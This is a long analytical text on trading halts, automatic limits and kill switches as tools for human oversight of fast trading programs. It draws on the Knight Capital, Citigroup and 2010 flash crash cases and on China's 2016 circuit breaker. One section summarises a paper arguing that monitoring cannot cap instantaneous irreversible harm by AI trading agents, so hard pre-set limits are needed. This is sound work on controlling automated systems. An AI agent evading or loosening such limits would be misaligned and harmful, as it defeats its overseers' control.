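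A random threshold would spread the incentive to sell early over a wider range of prices, but would not remove it. Suppose that each morning a computer secretly picks a threshold between 5 and 9 percent, with every value equally likely. When the market is down 5 percent, a further fall of a tenth of a point has a 1 in 40 chance of causing a halt. With a fixed threshold of 7 percent, the same fall cannot cause a halt at 5 percent down but is certain to cause one at 6.9. The random threshold therefore removes the single known trigger point, but gives traders a reason to worry two points earlier. If the market falls 8 percent without a halt, the chance that the next tenth of a point will cause one rises to 1 in 10, and near 9 percent a halt is again almost certain after a small further fall.

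Another option is to let officials decide when to halt trading. In his review, Subrahmanyam argues that discretionary halts add "a random element" that weakens the magnet effect. Officials can also consider more than the price and leave the market open if it is falling for good reason. He thinks they should use this power rarely. But he concedes that investors may lose trust if halts look arbitrary. Officials deciding during a crash also need time to notice and understand the problem, just as a trading firm's staff do.

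It may be better to change what the trigger measures. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019), a price threshold by itself draws the price toward it, and a halt triggered by a set level of volatility causes less extra turbulence than one triggered by price. Madhavan (1992), whom Sifat and Mohamad also discuss, proposed tying the trigger to recent trading volume and spreads. Hui Chen, who helped develop the optimist and pessimist model, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading and set wider thresholds in markets that normally swing more. Traders could learn to anticipate these triggers too, and a rush to trade itself raises volatility, but the triggers would be less likely to halt a market that was falling smoothly on real news.

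All these remedies give up some predictability, which is also valuable. According to IOSCO, some regulators and exchanges believe that fixed and reliable rules keep investors trading in turbulent markets, because people know how the exchange will handle their orders. As a compromise, IOSCO suggests that an exchange that hides its exact thresholds still describe in general how it sets them.

Predictable halts also help the people who supervise trading programs. A firm can test how its programs behave when a 7 percent fall halts trading, and decide beforehand who will check what during the 15-minute pause. An unannounced halt can come after a program has bought futures but before it has sold the matching shares. Staff would then have to spend part of the pause working out what the firm owns before they could look for a fault.

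## The case for automatic limits: Knight Capital, Citigroup and the rules on stopping

Another way to supervise fast programs is to rely less on people in an emergency. On this view, people should set limits beforehand, when nobody is losing money, and machines should enforce them by rejecting orders that exceed them or stopping the program, whether or not anyone is watching.

Two enforcement cases test this view better than studies of prices, because their evidence concerns oversight rather than market quality. In both, regulators reconstructed when the alerts arrived, who received them and what those people did.

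### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program cost it more than $460 million. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The program was an order router, which split a customer's order, known as the parent order, into smaller child orders and sent those to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the code and never retested Power Peg.

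In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a colleague to check the work. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Because the counting step was gone, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

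Only 212 customer orders went through the faulty code. In about 45 minutes the router turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

Knight could have caught the fault before it lost any money. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had 89 minutes to find the fault before trading began, almost twice as long as it later lasted. Nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. A trading halt of the same length would have been no more useful, because staff did not know there was anything to look for.

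Once the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that temporarily held trades the firm's systems could not match to customer orders. But the account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one had come from. Their main risk screen sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so a person had to know a limit by heart to see that the firm had exceeded it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its figures became inaccurate.

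The technology team looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. If they had disconnected the router first, the mistaken repair would have done no harm.

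An automatic limit could have stopped the trading without anyone diagnosing the fault. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the total positions in the account, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The final positions came to $6.65 billion, or about $148 million for each minute of the fault. At an even pace, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Knight lost about seven cents for every dollar of position, so an automatic stop at $2 million might have kept the loss to around $140,000. The firm already used this kind of control in one of its trading groups, where certain strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

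### A router at a tenth of the speed

Knight lost an average of $10.2 million for every minute the fault lasted, including any losses from closing the positions later. By the earlier harm formula, a router that sent orders ten times more slowly would have lost about $46 million over the same 45 minutes. The saving might have been larger, because Knight's own trades were moving prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, and prices moved by over 10 percent.

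The throttle would have reduced Knight's loss even if it had made the fault much slower to detect. If the router had run at a tenth of the speed and nobody had noticed until the close, it would have lost about $400 million over the six-and-a-half-hour trading day, slightly less than Knight actually lost.

Slower trading might also have helped staff understand the fault, since the risk screen lagged only when volume was high. But it would not have made anyone read the emails, separated the mixed positions in the account or given the technology team guidance on when to disconnect. It would also have delayed orders on every ordinary day, and the router handled at least 1 percent of all trading in US-listed shares, for customers who expected their orders to trade promptly. A connected limit would have interfered little with ordinary trading, as long as normal business stayed below it, and would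 have stopped the fault far sooner.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's London-based trading company, had many automatic limits in place on 2 May 2022, when one of its traders made a very large typing error. Two UK regulators later fined the company a total of £61.6 million. They were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of financial firms and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe how the error passed from the trader's screen to the market.

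The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order system accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. At about $7,684 a unit, this created a basket of sell orders worth $444 billion. Because a data feed was missing, the field the trader checked multiplied the units by a default price of minus 1 and displayed minus 58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

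The system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss. The table shows what happened to the basket, using the FCA's figures.

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
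| Automatic controls suspended orders that had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold before the cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks applied to single orders of more than $2 billion or 200 million shares, and they removed 56 percent of the basket's value. No hard block limited the total value of the basket. Citigroup's New York desk had such a block, introduced in 2013 and set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the company had not extended it to Europe. The FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the whole incident.

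The soft blocks covered baskets above $100 million, single orders above $50 million and orders for more than 30 percent of a stock's average daily trading. The basket set off 711 warnings, which the system listed in a single pop-up window. The trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks, and the one about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list. That warning included no figure because market data were missing. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings", then clicked "OK" in a second window that showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. That was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell.

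Both windows paused the order until a person responded, so the trader could have taken as long as necessary to read them. The incident is good evidence for automatic limits, because the hard blocks removed more than half of the basket without anyone having to read anything.

Citigroup was also lucky that the remaining orders went to an algorithm designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, in line with the usual pattern of trading. The algorithm was meant to get a fair average price, but it also slowed the selling. By the time of the cancellation, it had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion of orders it received. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

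The incident is a rare record of how long a person took to find and stop a real trading fault. The orders began to trade at 8:56:40. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen for an unrelated reason, to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade, and saw a large and growing position in the wrong direction. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. Noticing the problem took over ten minutes, while understanding it, deciding what to do and acting took about three and a half. A five-minute trading halt would have been long enough to diagnose the problem and cancel the orders, but not to notice it in the first place. The error cost Citigroup $48 million, or about $3.5 million for each minute the orders were live.

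The staff responsible for catching such errors did worse than the trader. Those who normally monitored these orders were on leave, and the staff covering for them usually dealt with outside clients. The monitoring system produced 284 alerts about orders above $25 million within six seconds, but the covering staff did not pass them on. As share prices fell, they phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering staff at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

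### The rules on limits and kill switches

The main US rule on automatic limits was already in force when Knight's router failed. The SEC adopted this market access rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires them to have controls reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed "appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds". The controls must also catch orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones. Each broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

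Knight had carried out such a review and concluded that it complied. In the review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that, through a drafting error, stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying with the rule.

The rule lets each broker set its own limits, and examiners still find poor ones. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds or exempted some aggressively priced orders from their price checks. FINRA also expects firms to restore a limit after changing it temporarily.

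European rules specify the limits in more detail. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, lists five in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). They restrict an order's price, value and volume, the number of messages a firm sends, and the number of times an algorithm repeats a trade without human approval. Firms must enforce these limits with hard blocks. ESMA strongly recommends adding soft blocks with lower thresholds, and suggests requiring traders to take a deliberate step to override a soft block, such as retyping the order's details. Retyping the basket might have helped Citigroup's trader spot the error, but the trader might also have repeated it by entering 58 million in the same box.

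EU firms must have a kill switch, which is the most drastic of several possible responses to an alert. Staff may instead cancel one order, stop an algorithm in one instrument, in one market or everywhere, or withdraw the firm from a market. ESMA expects firms to write down beforehand which response fits which situation. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to stop it without that company's consent. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm whenever they change the logic of its kill switch.

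Exchanges can also operate kill switches against individual members. An exchange's switch can still work when the member's own systems have failed, and the exchange's staff have no losing position to defend. But they see only the orders sent to their own market. If a firm has bought shares on one exchange and sold matching futures on another, staff at either exchange may mistake a balanced position for a dangerous one. Regulators therefore treat the exchange's controls as a backup. ESMA tells firms not to rely solely on them, and FINRA criticises brokers that take no part when an exchange sets their financial limits.

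### What supervisors found

Recent reviews suggest that most firms now have automatic limits but manage them unevenly. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran the checks on their own servers, so an order over the limit could not leave the firm. But some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand well how they worked.

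Testing varied more. Some firms regularly ran their algorithms through simulations of past market crises and added new crises as they happened. Others used simple simulations with a narrow range of conditions, and firms that bought algorithms relied on their suppliers' tests. The FCA does not report how firms test or use their kill switches. It disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal assurances of improvement from two of the firms.

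The EU began its review in response to the market fall of May 2022. ESMA and national regulators sent questionnaires to a sample of firms and found that most had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management. But ESMA (2024) describes the ways firms set up and govern those controls as "often divergent and not always robust".

Neither the FCA nor ESMA estimated how many faults the limits stopped or how much money they saved. Enforcement cases cannot supply these estimates, because regulators investigate the orders that get through. The public rarely hears of a mistaken order that a limit rejects at once, so the published cases probably make automatic limits look worse than they are. ESMA now expects firms to count how often each limit blocks an order. Those counts would need careful interpretation, because a limit that blocks orders every day may be stopping sound ones, and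 one that never blocks any may be too loose to catch mistakes.

### Harm that no monitor can undo

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make a theoretical argument for limiting in advance what AI agents, including those that trade, can do. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They argue that monitoring can control harm that builds up gradually, but cannot cap the risk of harm that is instant and irreversible.

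For gradual harm, their condition is close to common sense:

*time to detect + time to react < time before the program breaks its limit*

In their example, a trading agent's borrowing is growing and will exceed its limit in 20 seconds. A monitor takes noisy readings and needs about 35 of them to detect a problem reliably. If it takes ten readings a second, it detects the problem in 3.5 seconds and can stop the agent in time. With one reading every 30 seconds, it would need more than 17 minutes by the same formula.

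Irreversible harm works differently in the model. A trade that has executed, or a payment that has gone out, is final at once. Nagaraj and Lee assume that catastrophic actions of this kind occur at random, at an average rate *r*. Over a period of length *T*:

*chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − e^(−rT)*

If the rate is one in 1,000 per trading day, the chance of a catastrophe over a year of 250 trading days is 22 percent. The formula has no term for monitoring, so adding monitors or checking faster leaves that chance unchanged. The only way to lower it is to reduce the rate by preventing the agent from taking dangerous actions. Halving the rate lowers the chance to 12 percent, and making every such action impossible lowers it to zero. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a hard limit at the point where orders leave the firm, which stops the agent from sending any order above the cap.

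Nagaraj and Lee's proof is short because it relies mostly on one assumption, that the catastrophic action takes no time and occurs at a rate that depends only on which actions are available to the agent. Nothing a monitor or supervisor does while the agent is running can change that rate. This excludes the most obvious way monitoring could help, which is to notice early signs of trouble and shut the agent down before it does anything irreversible. Real faults sometimes give such signs, and Knight's staff received 97 of them before the first bad trade.

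The argument also applies better to a single disastrous action than to many small ones that add up. Each of Knight's 4 million trades was final as soon as it executed, but no single trade did much damage. A supervisor who stopped the router after the first minute could not have reversed the trades already made, but would have prevented nearly all of the loss.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that monitoring can help if an action takes time to become final. They count a compulsory settlement delay or a confirmation step as prevention, because someone has to build it into the system beforehand. Their argument therefore supports some throttles as well as limits, because a delay before an irreversible action is useful if it is longer than it takes to detect the problem and react. But people may not use the delay well. Citigroup's second pop-up window was a confirmation step, and the trader clicked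 through it.

The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee leave estimating real rates to later work. Their formula is most useful for deciding where a hard limit is essential. If one action could ruin the firm and nobody could reverse it, the firm should not rely on a person to catch it.

### Limits that miss the fault

Automatic limits rely on human judgement exercised in advance, which can be poor or out of date. Citigroup's $2 billion limit on single orders was so high that the company cut it to $250 million three days after the incident. Another control suspended sales of a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff raised the trigger from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, during the turmoil at the start of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would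 have suspended more at 5 percent.

Traders also have reasons to loosen limits that get in their way, so a limit they can change at will is little better than a warning. The PRA found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a size limit in one of the company's systems 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval.

Other faults stay below the limit. Knight's unwanted trades averaged about 100 shares each, so no sensible cap on the size of a single order would have caught them. Only a check that added up the child orders and compared the total with the customer's order would have revealed the fault, and Knight's router had no such check. ESMA now expects firms to run one whenever an algorithm splits up an order, specifically to catch loops.

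Limits on totals can still miss a great deal. After the 2022 incident, Citigroup gave its European desk the same $4 billion basket limit as New York, nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell. A program that loses a little on each trade could stay inside every limit for weeks. People are better placed to catch that sort of fault because they have time to notice it and know what the program is supposed to achieve. Hard limits are most valuable against faults that are too large or too fast for anyone to handle.

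A limit can also fail for the same reason as the thing it guards against. At Citigroup, missing market data made the wrong order value look right and also removed the figure from the warning about the basket's total. The PRA criticised the company for testing its systems one at a time, without following an order from one system to the next. Tests that followed an order through could have exposed gaps between the controls.

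### Stopping halfway and starting again

Many trades have two halves, and a limit that stops only one of them can create a new risk. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from an account at another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number of shares at the day's closing price. Both orders exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million for a single order, so the exchange rejected them. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent an order for 2 million shares to the closing auction in time. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over. Without a matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million, according to the PRA.

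The exchange's limit worked as designed, and the loss came from restoring only part of the trade. Hard blocks on single orders could similarly unbalance a genuine basket by stopping the largest orders and letting the rest through, leaving the firm with a lopsided position. Blocking the whole basket avoids this but leaves the firm exposed to the risk the basket was meant to offset.

Knight still had to deal with $6.65 billion of positions after it stopped its router. Stopping one firm can also affect others. If many firms' limits take effect at once, as trading firms' own pauses did on 6 May 2010, the orders that normally steady prices disappear.

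After an automatic stop, someone has to decide whether to restart. At Citigroup, the desk monitoring the algorithm could release suspended orders to the market. On 2 May, while controls were suspending orders worth $163 billion, that power lay with the covering desk, whose staff did not know the orders were a mistake. Under ESMA's guidance, a trader should not be able to lift a hard block, even with someone else's consent, until the limit has been thoroughly reviewed, and risk and compliance staff should take part in any change. ESMA does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of its traders. Nor does it consider an IT department equipped to challenge them, and Knight had relied mainly on its technology team.

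Such a review takes time, and a firm with half-finished trades may be losing money while it waits. Suppose an automatic limit had stopped Knight's router in the first second. The technology team might still have blamed the new code, removed it from the seven healthy servers and restarted the router with the fault on all eight. If the limit had stayed in place, it would have stopped the router again almost at once, and each failed restart would have cost Knight roughly another $140,000.

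## Three kinds of pause on 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, three throttles acted within minutes of one another. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in its main share index future for five seconds. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in individual shares while other exchanges carried on. Many trading firms' programs also paused automatically so that staff could work out what was happening. People on all sides of the debate about throttles cite this day, often without saying which throttle they mean.

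The SEC investigated with the CFTC, the US futures regulator. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their three joint reports: preliminary findings from May 2010, final findings from September 2010 and recommendations from February 2011.

### The sale, the fall and the recovery

Share prices were already down that day on worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion in total, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next; if they exchanged 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000.

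Fast traders were passing many of the same contracts back and forth, so high volume did not mean there were plenty of buyers. The final findings compare the sale with an earlier one, which the same company carried out using manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in the earlier sale and about 20 minutes on 6 May, when the market was already under stress.

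The E-mini fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4 percent in the next 23 (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, *The Flash Crash*). Index arbitrage spread the fall to the share market, as it had in 1987.

The fund's program kept selling after the price hit bottom. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by CFTC and SEC staff, reports that it finished at around 2:51. It therefore sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. The market recovered because buyers came back, even though the program was still selling.

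### Five seconds in the futures market

CME's pause, called Stop Logic, guarded against a chain reaction of stop orders. Many investors limit their losses with stop orders to sell, which become live orders when the price falls to a chosen level. But if several are set just below the current price, executing one can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic paused trading when executing the waiting stop orders would have moved the E-mini's price more than 6 index points, or about 0.6 percent, in either direction.

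By 2:45:28 p.m. the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the amount at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, told the Senate that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The spread widened from its usual quarter of a point to 6.5 points for less than a millisecond. No person could have reacted in time, so only an automatic trigger could have started the pause when it did.

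During the pause, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, as they can in CME's short pauses today. CME's system then set a single starting price from the orders it had collected, using an auction like the one that opens each trading day. According to CME Group, the market reopened with a spread of a quarter of a point and then rose by more than 40 points.

Five seconds is too short to form a considered view of a falling market, but traders had been watching the fall for 13 minutes. Someone who had already decided that the E-mini was cheap could have entered an order in five seconds, so the pause may have given people time to act on judgements they had already made.

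The pause could also have worked without human judgement. It kept a batch of stop orders from executing when there were almost no buyers, and gave trading programs time to send new bids. The auction reduced the price uncertainty that worried Greenwald and Stein.

The main evidence that the pause caused the recovery is that the price stopped falling exactly when the pause began. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the system is built to pause the market when the price is plunging and buy orders are scarce, which is also when a rebound is most likely. In slides on their research, Kirilenko and colleagues offer another explanation, that long-term investors stepped in once the price had dropped far enough. Both explanations could be true, since low prices might have attracted the buyers and the pause might have helped them trade.

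One afternoon is too little evidence to settle this question. Stop Logic had also paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in the fall of 2008, under conditions that CFTC and SEC staff considered similar. A better test would compare what happened after many such pauses with what happened after equally sharp falls that almost triggered one.

Members of the committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. That distinction is sensible because a few seconds may be enough to refill an order book when nothing about the companies has changed, but not for investors to work out what a war or a bank failure means for share prices.

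There is little evidence that the pause improved human oversight. The program that had been selling since 2:32 continued afterwards. It was following its instructions correctly, but giving it instructions that ignored price was a poor decision. A supervisor would have had to notice within five seconds that these instructions no longer suited the market, and then stop the program.

### What the fastest traders did

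In the published version of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined confidential records of every E-mini trade during regular share-trading hours from 3 to 6 May, which identified more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but never held much compared with the amount they traded. They classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest, almost 200 on an average day, as market makers. They based these groups on behaviour in the three days before the crash, so an account that behaved differently on 6 May stayed in its group.

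The researchers then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. The high-frequency traders' pattern hardly changed while the market was falling. They bought some contracts as the price fell, but together they never held more than about 4,000, a small fraction of the 75,000 the fund was selling. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 of their contracts, and the price fell further. The market makers' pattern changed, and they kept the contracts they had bought early in the crash until after the pause.

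The fastest programs should have traded differently after the pause if it had made them more cautious. Some individual measures of their trading did shift during the recovery, but the researchers found little evidence of a change when they tested all the measures together. They also could not see what traders did during the five seconds, because their data covered only completed trades, not orders entered and then cancelled.

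In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues nevertheless recommended more pauses of this kind, arguing that fast traders race ahead of everyone else when the price is about to move. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders made 34 percent of all sales at the best bid, but 55 percent of those that used up the last 100 contracts before the bid fell. An auction removes this advantage because everyone's orders trade together at one price. The argument is reasonable, but the study did not test it, because it does not show how traders would have behaved that day without a pause. The published version's conclusion omits the recommendation.

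### The New York exchange's slow mode

The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for calming trading in a volatile share, called a liquidity replenishment point. When the price moved too far too quickly, the exchange stopped executing orders in that share automatically and temporarily switched to an auction in which people on its trading floor could take part. The purpose was much the same as that of CME's pause, but only CME traded the E-mini, while many other exchanges and private trading systems traded the same shares as the New York Stock Exchange.

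US rules generally stop one exchange from executing a trade at a worse price than another is displaying. But they do not protect quotes that traders cannot reach immediately and automatically, so while a share was in slow mode in New York, a seller could trade elsewhere at prices below New York's bids. Suppose New York had plenty of bids at $60, while the other exchanges had a few at $59 and the next at $45. A seller willing to wait for New York's auction might have received about $60, while a large market order sent elsewhere would have used up the bids at $59 and sold the rest of the order at $45.

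New York slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, at 2:45:52, when the E-mini was already recovering. The shares opened that day at $61.91, fell as low as $39.37 and closed at $60.95, according to The Trade. CME Group writes in a note on the crash that Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after New York slowed trading in them, as traders' orders went to other markets that may have had fewer buyers. CME had an interest in contrasting this with its own pause.

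In their preliminary findings, the regulators' staff reported two opposing views of the slow mode and did not choose between them. One was that it took buyers out of the market by sending orders elsewhere. The other was that it attracted new buyers in New York, who absorbed some of the selling. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, was more willing to blame the differences between exchanges. Euromoney's *FX comment* quotes her view that "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" had made the disruption worse.

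New York slowed the shares that were already moving fastest, so many of them would probably have kept falling anyway. Their fall afterwards is therefore poor evidence that slow mode did harm, just as the E-mini's rise after CME's pause is poor evidence that the pause helped.

There is better evidence that the slow mode was not the main cause of the worst collapses. About 70 percent of the securities that fell by 60 percent or more were exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that trade like shares. Almost all of these funds had their main listing on NYSE Arca, a separate exchange that had the same owner as the NYSE but did not use the slow mode. But US exchanges may stop sending orders to a rival that repeatedly takes more than a second to respond, and two did this to Arca shortly before 2:40 p.m. Regulators' staff suspected that this cut the funds off from some of their usual buyers.

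Executives from Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange soon agreed that a circuit breaker for a single share would have to apply in every market that traded that share. Chilton, the CFTC commissioner, called for a more standardised system of brief halts. The New York Stock Exchange retired its slow mode as market-wide price bands came in, though it maintained that the slow mode had brought real benefits, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*.

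### Firms that paused themselves

Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved beyond set limits. Unlike CME's five seconds, these pauses were meant to give people time to judge. The joint final findings, which draw on interviews with the firms, describe what staff tried to establish before they would resume:

- whether the price moves were real or came from faulty data
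- how much the firm had lost or gained that day, and whether it was close to its risk limits
- whether exchanges might later cancel some of its trades
- whether its systems could cope with the volume of orders.

Some staff also feared that something terrible had happened that they had not yet heard about. The fear was reasonable, since almost all prices were falling at once, but it was hard to rule out quickly because the news might not have reached them yet.

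Market makers were particularly worried that exchanges might cancel trades. Suppose a firm bought a share at $20 that had been trading at $60, then sold it at $40 for an apparent profit of $20. If the exchange cancelled the purchase as an obvious error but let the sale stand, the firm would have sold a share it did not own. It might then have to pay $60 to replace the share, losing $20. This risk gave the firms best placed to buy at absurdly low prices a good reason not to do so.

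After these checks, some firms widened their spreads, others offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely. The regulators' staff examined 12 high-frequency firms in the share market and found that six had cut back their trading at some point after 2:45. Two largely stopped for the rest of the day, and the other four cut back for one to 21 minutes. Some firms that usually filled small investors' orders themselves also began sending those orders to the exchanges, which added to the selling there just as bids were disappearing.

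About 86 percent of securities never fell as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 price. For some of the others, the only bids left were stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as one cent that market makers posted to satisfy a rule and never expected anyone to accept. Market orders to sell executed even at these prices, and each fall in price turned more stop orders into market orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

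Prices returned to sensible levels by about 3 p.m., once firms had checked their data and systems and begun trading again. This is better evidence of people using a pause than anything in the E-mini market, because the firms told investigators what they had checked. The checks probably took many firms several minutes, even though they had stopped their own systems and knew exactly when the pause had begun.

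| Throttle | Length | What it covered | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME's Stop Logic | 5 seconds | All trading in the E-mini | Traders could enter or cancel orders, but nobody had to approve the restart |
| New York's slow mode | Varied | One share on one exchange | Floor traders could take part in the auction |
| Firms' own pauses | From about a minute to the rest of the day | One firm's trading | Staff checked data, risks and systems, then decided whether to return |

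The firms' pauses involved the most human judgement, and the worst prices of the day came while they were in force. Each firm's decision to pause was reasonable on its own, because a firm that kept trading on data it did not trust could have lost heavily, as Knight Capital did two years later. But nobody was responsible for what would happen if they all paused at once. CME's pause avoided this problem because it held back buyers and sellers together, so sell orders could not execute while potential buyers were deciding whether to return.

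Regulators could also make the firms' checks quicker. In their preliminary findings, CFTC and SEC staff called for more consistent and predictable rules on cancelling trades. If a market maker knows in advance which trades an exchange will cancel, its staff have one less thing to check before they can start buying again.

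## Whether traders rush to trade before a halt

Traders had little warning of the pauses on 6 May 2010, so that day is a poor test of the magnet effect. China's market-wide circuit breaker is a better one because traders knew its thresholds in advance. Regulators suspended it in January 2016 after four trading days. Almost all the research on the Chinese breaker and on the magnet effect uses data on prices and orders, so the findings are about market quality, not human oversight.

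### Four days in China

China's stock market circuit breaker took effect on 1 January 2016, after the CSI 300, an index of shares that make up about 70 percent of the market's value, fell 45 percent between June and August 2015. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule. A 5 percent move in the index from its previous close stopped trading in shares and index futures for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move stopped it for the rest of the day.

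On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5 percent by 1:12 p.m., shortly after the lunch break, and trading halted until 1:27. The index then lost another two percentage points in less than seven minutes, and the market closed for the day at 1:33, almost an hour and a half early. On 7 January, the index was down 5 percent by 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening. Trading resumed at 9:57 and ended for the day at 9:58. Regulators suspended the rule from 8 January, after the market had lost more than 10 percent in four days.

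The second fall on each day looks like the magnet effect, because investors who still wanted to sell after the first halt knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. But the fall may also have happened because people who had been unable to sell for 15 minutes all had orders ready when the market reopened.

Jian and colleagues used second-by-second records of index futures to study the run-up to the first halt on each day. They found one of the three signs of a magnet effect they looked for. Sudden jumps, which they define as one-minute moves too large to fit the volatility of the previous hour, became more common near the threshold. Each percentage point closer to the threshold raised the chance of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6 percent. The other two signs were missing. The futures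 price fell in only about half of the following minutes, even when the index was within one percentage point of the threshold, and ordinary volatility did not rise significantly. Trading volume rose near the threshold, while the number of orders waiting at the best prices hardly changed. That fits Subrahmanyam's theory of traders who sell early.

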